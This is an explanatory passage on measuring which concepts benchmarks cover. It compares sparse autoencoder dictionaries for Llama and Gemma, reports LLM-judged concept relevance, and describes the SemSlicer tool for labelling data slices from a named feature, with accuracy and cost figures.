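The choice of dictionary also affects the result. Bohacek and colleagues found similar themes with Llama's and Gemma's dictionaries when they compared the best and worst concepts, but the examples of concepts missing from all the benchmarks differed. Llama's examples concern the assistant's conduct and regulation, while Gemma's include programming syntax, academic citations and repeated characters. Retraining an SAE can also produce different features. Choosing the better dictionary is difficult because the usual quality measures are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concludes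 that researchers should stop using two of the measures in the standard suite, including one based on removing spurious correlations.

Most concepts in a dictionary have nothing to do with any particular benchmark. Nine of the ten benchmarks lacked at least 30% of Llama's concepts, which sounds like a serious failing until one asks how many they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 45,199 concepts for relevance to twelve benchmarks, including two on programming, by asking whether activating a concept would plausibly help or hurt accuracy. These are some of the results for Llama's dictionary:

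| Benchmark | Relevant concepts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara (factual accuracy) | 15,616 | 34.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual accuracy) | 13,871 | 30.7% |
| SocialIQA (social common sense) | 9,445 | 20.9% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 4,423 | 9.8% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 2,232 | 4.9% |

WinoGrande could lack 95% of the dictionary's concepts and still contain every relevant one. The researchers have published the relevance ratings, so a curator can recalculate coverage for the relevant concepts alone. The ratings are only a rough guide, though. The same judge rated 53.1% of the concepts in Gemma's dictionary as relevant to Natural Questions, compared with 30.7% of those in Llama's.

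### Starting from a feature that a person names

A curator who already knows which features matter doesn't need a dictionary. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool for this case, SemSlicer, which takes a word or phrase from the curator and finds the examples that fit it. A keyword search often misses many of them. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 5.9% of the texts about location, and a longer list of phrases, written after careful inspection of the data, found 65%.

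SemSlicer first turns the phrase into a yes/no question, such as whether a text is related to Muslims. In its most accurate automatic version, GPT-4 Turbo answers the question for eight varied examples. A smaller, cheaper model, Flan-T5-XXL, then uses these answered examples to label the whole dataset.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 features already labeled in four datasets. The average F1 was 71.6% for the automatic version and 75.9% when a person helped write the question. With human help, F1 ranged from 96.5% for hate speech about trans people to 10.9% for online comments that mention men. Some apparent errors were faults in the human labels. The researchers judged that 24 of 40 comments SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly did belong.

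These labels were accurate enough to find groups where models did poorly. According to the original labels, models for judging sentiment or toxicity did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups. SemSlicer's labels identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

The models in this experiment are now old, so the accuracy and cost figures are out of date. Labelling 6,000 comments for one feature cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. At $1.70 per concept, checking all 45,199 rated Llama concepts would cost about $77,000. An SAE scores every concept in a single pass and adds only a few percent to the cost of running the model.

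A person may also need several attempts to name the right feature. One researcher who tried SemSlicer searched for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher had wanted texts about power imbalances, and a second search for those worked better.

A curator could combine the two approaches by using an SAE to propose missing concepts, discarding the irrelevant ones, and having a language model search the benchmark for each concept that remains. She would still need to read the questions it finds, because a few wrong matches could make an absent concept seem present.
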